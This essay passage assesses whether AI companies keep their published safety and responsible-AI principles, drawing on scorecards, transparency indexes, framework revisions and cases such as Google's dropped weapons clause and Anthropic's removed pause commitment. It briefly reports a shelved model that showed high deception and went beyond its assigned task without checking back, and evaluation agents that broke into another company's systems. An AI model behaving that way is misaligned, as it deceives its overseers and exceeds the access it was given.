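| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2 per cent, but some passed automatically because they make neither. The eight that make such content averaged 83.9 per cent.

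The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang's team give the average score as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five earned at most two of the three points each, so the average can't be higher than 21 per cent (10 of 48 points), and the abstract's figure must be the right one.

Differences between the companies' businesses explain some of the spread. Several signatories largely don't develop models, so they have little to do or report under a promise to guard unreleased weights. Apple also had only five months to publish anything before the cut-off date.

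The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies, and all scored within 17 points of one another. This is some evidence that practices have converged among a small group of companies that build similar products and share experts. But the Forum has also published advice on carrying out such commitments, so its members may simply know better what to document.

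Wang's team had no comparison group, so their scores can't show what the commitments achieved. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, for instance, but they had good reason to do that anyway because it helps sell the models. All 16 also earned a point for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, though nobody outside knows how much they told one another there.

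### When publishing is the promise

Transparency is the only common principle that a company keeps by publishing information, so an index of disclosure can test it directly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power used in training, the model itself, and what happens after its release.

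In the December 2025 edition of the transparency index, IBM scored 95 out of 100. The average across the 13 companies was 41, and the AI company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM and Google had published similar principles in 2018, but Google scored near the middle and earned no points for basic information about its model, such as its size and architecture. The gap is more likely due to IBM's customers than to its 2018 list having a separate heading for transparency, which Google's lacked. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want documentation before they buy. The three most transparent developers in the index all concentrate on business customers.

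IBM came first on the promise assessed here but seventh on the White House commitments, so neither score works as a general measure of responsibility.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) placed five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in the exact middle of its ranking. The paper suggests that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little reward for a high one. That would be a modest convergence, in which large competitors disclose only about as much as each other.

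The average fell by 17 points from the previous edition, partly because Stanford's team made several indicators more demanding and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. The other nine averaged about 49, compared with 58 for all companies in 2024, and seven of them scored lower than before.

The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Companies that prepare their own reports for the index score considerably higher than those whose information the researchers have to collect. In 2025 only 30 per cent of the companies that Stanford's team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that a company published nothing, or that it published something somewhere obscure and didn't help anyone find it.

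### Safety grades for nine developers

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has a wider scope. It covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and they could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute converted the grades into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

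The table shows the overall scores and the grades for two of the six areas. The grade for safety frameworks depends on what a company has written, while the grade for current harms depends mainly on test results and reported incidents.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
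| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Only the first four companies and xAI had published a safety framework. METR's counts show that their frameworks share an outline, but their overall scores range from 2.66 down to 0.65. Mistral still had not published one more than a year after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit.

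The Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and this affects a few of its indicators. Companies get credit for answering its survey, which only five of the nine did, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company can decline to sign that statement and still test its models well. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, so they can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

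### Asking the chatbots

Aaronson and Moreno (2025) tried to get closer to companies' conduct by questioning their chatbots. For *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, they read the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, counted words in the companies' technical documents, and asked each company's chatbot how its developers had trained it to respect users' rights, promote fairness, include different groups and uphold democratic values, and how user feedback had influenced it.

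On their websites, Google presented a broad vision of responsible AI and OpenAI concentrated on safety, while xAI and DeepSeek left out most of the usual subjects. None of the four explained how its commitments affected the design of its chatbot or named the people accountable for keeping them.

Technical documents were available for three of the companies. Aaronson and Moreno found 391 uses of their keywords in about 97,900 words, which is 0.4 per cent (the paper prints ".004%"). "Safety" and related forms made up 184 of the 391, and "human rights" never appeared. The total is too high, because the count for "accountable" includes the word "account", and more than half of DeepSeek's 65 hits were forms of "open", which in a technical report often refers to open-source software.

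The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the companies' websites. All four answered the question about rights by discussing privacy, and all said that their developers had filtered the training data to reduce bias. DeepSeek's technical report mentioned safety once, in a chart, yet its chatbot gave detailed examples of fair and inclusive behaviour.

Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots predict likely words, but argue that the answers still reflect the companies' training priorities. That seems optimistic, because a chatbot usually has no reliable record of its own training. It has also learned from many web pages on which companies describe responsible AI, so it can repeat the standard account whether or not it is true of its developer. The answers are better evidence of how widespread the vocabulary has become than of those priorities. The researchers could have tested conduct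 by giving the chatbots tasks that would reveal bias or carelessness, such as ranking job applicants or replying to a teenager in distress.

### What outsiders can observe directly

Most of these studies would give no credit to a company that reviews every product carefully but publishes nothing about it. Although 12.4 per cent of companies report a human oversight policy, we can't tell from that figure alone how many have one. If nearly all companies with a policy publish it, the share that have one is only slightly above 12.4 per cent. If a third publish it, the share is about 37 per cent, and if one in eight does, nearly every company has a policy.

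Companies can reasonably keep some information private. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights might help a thief, and companies can't always reveal what they have told a government. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did, so silence there counts as a failure. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two of that commitment's seven indicators because Wang and colleagues found no adequate account of its model's limitations or suitable uses.

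Even full disclosure can mislead. Wang's team gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations. They also said that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Under their rules, a company earned credit for a constructive step even when it also did something that worked against that step.

The Future of Life Institute found a similar mismatch in whistleblowing. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the signer from criticising the company.

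Only a minority of the indicators in these studies observe conduct without relying on the company's own account.

| Indicator | What outsiders observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | How a released model responds to standard tests | Cover the model, not the company's procedures |
| Safeguards against tampering | Whether customers can remove a model's protections by retraining it | Hard to compare between open and closed models |
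| Safety incidents | Harm that reached the press or the courts | Popular products attract more reports, and some remain allegations |
| Whistleblowing record | How a company treated people who raised concerns | Most cases stay private |
| Promised publications | Whether the document exists | Its contents may be untrue |

Most of these belong to the area the Institute calls current harms. Two of that area's four benchmark indicators come from Stanford and test things like resistance to harmful requests, and a third, from the Center for AI Safety, covers honesty under pressure. One reviewer called passing such tests "basic functionality", and companies with good results had still faced lawsuits over users' self-harm and deaths. xAI received a failing grade in this area after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual images, including some of minors.

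The two columns of grades give a rough idea of whether written commitments predict conduct. With the letters converted to numbers, the correlation between the columns is about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of that comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do best in both. Among the other six companies, the correlation is only about 0.1. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which both had one. Reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, so law may have produced some of their conduct even without a published framework.

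Nine companies are too few to settle the question. The reviewers also knew whose framework they were reading, so a good opinion of a company could have raised all its grades. Still, a frontier safety framework seems to be a reasonable sign of better conduct at the three leading developers and a poor one elsewhere.

### Nobody has audited the frameworks

No outside body appears to have published a full audit of whether a developer follows its frontier safety framework. Stelling and colleagues graded only the texts and warned that documented commitments may not match practice. The Institute also graded the texts, and it had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

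An auditor would need access to test records, internal messages and the people who approve releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from more than two dozen organisations, proposes third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. The Institute's reviewers found that almost no company currently obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Where outsiders do test models, developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", so its staff had already been exposed to any risks the testers might find.

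Companies rarely promise an audit of their frameworks. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling's team assessed scored zero for involving even internal auditors. Anthropic's 2026 policy does provide for an independent review of its risk reports in some cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the review applies when Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted" and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

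Vague wording would make an auditor's job harder. Stelling's team found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by briefly discussing one at a meeting. Developers also don't always list the changes when they revise their frameworks, so an auditor would first have to establish which version applied on the day of a release.

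California's SB 53 gives these details legal weight, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation, according to METR. The law's first public dispute came soon after it took effect, when Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the release as a case of evading the rules. The Midas Project tracks violations and changes to companies' safety policies, but only from public documents. If California brought a case, its investigators could demand internal records that none of the researchers behind these scorecards has seen.

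## What happens to the principles when keeping them is costly?

Outsiders can't demand a company's internal records, so they learn most about its principles when keeping one would threaten a contract, a launch date or revenue. Almost any company will publish a statement on safety, because doing so means giving up very little. Sincere and symbolic adopters are more likely to behave differently from each other once safety means losing a sale.

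In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are sincere about a principle and 100 have adopted it only as a symbol. While the principle is easy to keep, 95 of the sincere companies and 90 of the symbolic ones keep it, so learning that a company kept it raises the probability that it is sincere only from 50 to 51 per cent. When keeping the principle requires a large sacrifice, 60 sincere companies and 15 symbolic ones still keep it. Sincere companies then make up 80 per cent of those that keep it and 32 per cent of those that break it. In this example, keeping the principle despite the sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity than breaking it is of insincerity, because sincere companies also give way under enough pressure.

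Keeping a principle is costly only if it leaves the company worse off overall. A company that cancels an unpopular product may gain more in reputation than it loses in sales.

### Google's weapons clause

Google turned down military work in the year it published its principles. EPIC, a privacy group, reports in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the company did not renew its contract for Project Maven. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. Google might have lost the bid anyway, so what it gave up was worth less than $10 billion.

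On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its 2018 list of AI principles with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table shows what happened to the four uses of AI the company had refused to pursue.

| Refused in 2018 | February 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh potential risks |
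| Weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Google's work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of both |

The clauses that named a kind of product disappeared, and the more general ones survived in some form. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, cited global competition for leadership in AI. It said that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. The post didn't mention that the weapons and surveillance clauses had gone. A letter published by Senator Markey's office complained that the closest Google came to mentioning this was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly. A year later, Google (2026)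 gave a more neutral reason, saying that the update reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

No law required Google to drop either clause. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that the revision came weeks after Sundar Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. That timing is consistent with Google hoping for government business, but also with the reason Google gave. Google had not promised to keep the list unchanged, and in 2018 it had declared "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

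Google's principles became more like Microsoft's and IBM's when it deleted its weapons clause, since their 2018 lists had none. A survey mapping companies' principles would count this as convergence. But on the same day, Google extended its frontier safety framework, adding recommendations for protecting models from theft and a section on systems that deliberately undermine human control.

### Researchers, teams and computing power

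In its 2018 list, Google also promised scientific excellence, including "open inquiry". In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. Gebru said Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out in March 2021.

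Google was developing the technology that the paper criticised, so open inquiry conflicted with its commercial interests. But the two sides disagree about the facts, and outsiders can't tell how managers would have treated an equally contentious paper that didn't threaten the business.

Two years later, Microsoft and Meta reorganised their teams during the rush to release generative AI. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about that reorganisation, a Microsoft executive described very strong pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it had added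 staff for this work elsewhere.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products, The Information reported. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Such a move could give specialists more influence, since they often used to hear about products too late to change them. It could also leave them reporting to the managers whose launches they might need to delay. We can't tell which happened from the number of people on an ethics team.

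OpenAI's promise was easier to check because it included a number. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI could otherwise have used that computing power to develop or run products.

Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

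Since the promise covered four years, OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come. The promised amount was also based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, that amount would have fallen to 10 per cent of the total after one year and 5 per cent after two. The promise would therefore probably have become easier to keep, but the team lasted less than a year.

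*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) distinguishes ethics washing from another explanation for cases like these, ethics suppression. A company may be sincere and have working review bodies, but those bodies lose influence over decisions as competition grows. Schedules leave less time for review, reviewers can't take a dispute to someone with the power to stop a launch, and responsibility is divided among too many departments.

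If a company's principles were only for show, its reviewers probably had little power from the start. If competition reduced their power, records should show that they delayed or changed fewer launches as rivals sped up. The shrinking of Microsoft's team fits the second pattern. The Google departures fit it less well because they happened before ChatGPT intensified competition in late 2022.

Frimpong's evidence can't settle the matter. One researcher coded public documents about four companies (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft), without interviews or internal records. Frimpong also chose companies that faced strong competition and already had a documented controversy. With no companies under weaker competition for comparison, the study can't show that competition made the difference. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different remedies. Giving reviewers the power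 to delay a launch would help a sincere company under pressure, but a company that only wanted good publicity could appoint reviewers who never used that power.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced the clause that lets the company lower its requirements when a rival's safeguards are weaker. The *Preparedness Framework* allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledges the change publicly. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

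OpenAI reasons that a careless rival would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose attackers always choose the less protected of two models, causing 10 units of harm if either has weak safeguards and 1 unit if both have strong ones. If one company is careless, the other prevents no harm by keeping strong safeguards. If both are careless, each can truthfully say that improving its own model alone would make no difference, although together they could prevent 9 units. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but it would still allow very weak ones if the rival has hardly any.

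OpenAI's framework also lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the things its Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The condition about public acknowledgement appears only in the later section on lowering requirements, so reviewers could give some weight to a rival's weak protections without an announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has lowered any requirements under that section.

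The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks through the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that its Model Spec, usage rules and misuse investigations would address it. The company therefore still had rules on manipulation, but a high persuasion score could no longer trigger the framework's requirements for release.

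Google DeepMind had put a similar condition in its framework in February 2025. The company said that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole field uses them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state close to causing a catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed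 the commitment to pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued in the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

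Anthropic is right that its rivals wouldn't stop if it alone paused. But its history suggests that one company's commitment can influence others, since competitors and legislators took up the idea of a safety framework after Anthropic published the first one. Rivals can also use the same argument against pausing, and if every company does, none will pause.

The new policy contains an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Time reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic had never publicly invoked the old commitment to pause, so it changed the promise before having to act on it, and a researcher who counted only broken promises would miss the change.

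Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of its versions, so readers can check each change far more easily than they could check Google's. Five of these versions took effect between February and July 2026.

### Delays, refusals and withdrawals

Companies have also given up business or time in ways that fit their principles.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restrict facial recognition, June 2020 | Sales to police forces | Amazon later extended its one-year ban |
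| Anthropic keeps two limits on military use, February 2026 | A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and other defence business | The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk |
| OpenAI halts a sexually explicit chatbot, March 2026 | A planned product | No release date |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | Two weeks of training on its latest models, and longer on the largest run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
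| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models, November 2026 | Sales of its next model | Its shares rose |

Concern for their reputations most likely explains the three companies' decisions in 2020. They acted within four days of one another, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers had shown years earlier that some of these systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, so the evidence of bias was not new.

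The Pentagon dispute is the strongest example of a company acting on principle. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even though the government threatened to punish it for refusing. Legal pressure therefore worked against its decision. But Anthropic also had a reputation for caution to protect with customers and staff, and its argument that current models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons was partly about product quality. It took this stand in the same week that it dropped its commitment to pause.

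OpenAI had several reasons to drop its explicit chatbot. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, citing the Financial Times, reports that employees and investors worried about minors, emotional dependence and whether the product fitted the company's mission. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect users. A company without AI principles might have made the same decision to avoid lawsuits and unhappy investors.

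The training pause came after AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause was a response to the break-in. Such a break-in would have pushed almost any company to secure its systems. The framework better explains OpenAI's later decision to extend monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools, which it made once it suspected that the model was at the Critical level.

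OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run it, excluding training. The figure resembles the 2023 promise but is a percentage of a different base. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 2 per cent of the total.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported a rewrite on 18 August, 11 days after OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. On the same day, OpenAI still described the rewrite as future work.

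OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Those are alignment failures, but they would also make the model a poor product, since customers don't want an agent that hides its mistakes or changes files it was told to leave alone. The decision would be stronger evidence that OpenAI acted on principle if the model had failed a test that customers didn't care about.

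OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, so the delay was short. But other releases were delayed too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, acknowledges that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

California's SB 53 may also explain some of this caution. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU. The company says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The two documents could help researchers separate the effects of law and principle. If OpenAI later weakened only the voluntary practices, that would suggest it had kept the required ones because of the law.

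On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had removed its written commitment to pause nine months earlier, so a company's conduct can be stricter than its policy as well as looser. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped and that AI safety advocates had been criticising the company. Investors evidently didn't expect the pause to do much damage, or they took it as a sign of a very capable model.

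*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary actions alongside proposals for legislation. Such a law would impose similar costs on competitors, so the pause may serve both the principle and Anthropic's case for the law.

### Do companies retreat together?

The clauses about competitors appeared within about six months of each other. Anthropic added its broader exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind followed in February 2025, and OpenAI in April. Restrictions on military work also loosened within about a year. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its weapons clause in February 2025.

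Both patterns suggest that some of the pressures that spread commitments also act when companies loosen them. A government that is a large potential customer can exert coercive pressure to adopt commitments or to loosen them. Companies also watch their competitors, as Anthropic and OpenAI said they did here. Their statements are better evidence of influence than the similar dates, which aren't independent evidence because all these companies faced the same American government and the same race to sell generative AI. The companies might have loosened their military rules even if none had read another's policy.

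The companies have sometimes clearly diverged. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. In February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause that August with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic paused three months later. The companies seem to loosen written commitments at similar times more often than they make the same decision about a particular product or contract.

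### Which cases become known

The cases above are among the most famous, so they are a poor guide to how often companies keep their principles. Suppose companies face 1,000 decisions in which keeping a commitment is costly, and they keep it in 800 of them. If journalists report half of the 200 broken commitments but only 5 per cent of those kept, the public hears about 100 broken commitments and 40 kept ones. Broken commitments then make up 71 per cent of the known cases but only 20 per cent of all the decisions.

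A tally of scandals would leave out the commitments that companies quietly keep, because these rarely make the news. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, records that the company met one of its goals nearly three months early. It had promised to build an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, one at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, so the entry is weaker evidence than an outside test. The company has since moved the entry to an archive of former goals.

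The evidence can also be biased in companies' favour. Companies have good reason to publicise expensive precautions, and most of what is known about OpenAI's training pause comes from OpenAI. Small failures, such as a manager skipping a fairness test before a deadline, usually stay inside the company. Changes to published documents are the easiest to find, because anyone who saved the old version can compare it with the new one.

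A fairer sample would include every frontier model released in a given year, with a record of whether the developer completed the promised tests before each release. It would still miss models that companies cancelled without telling anyone.
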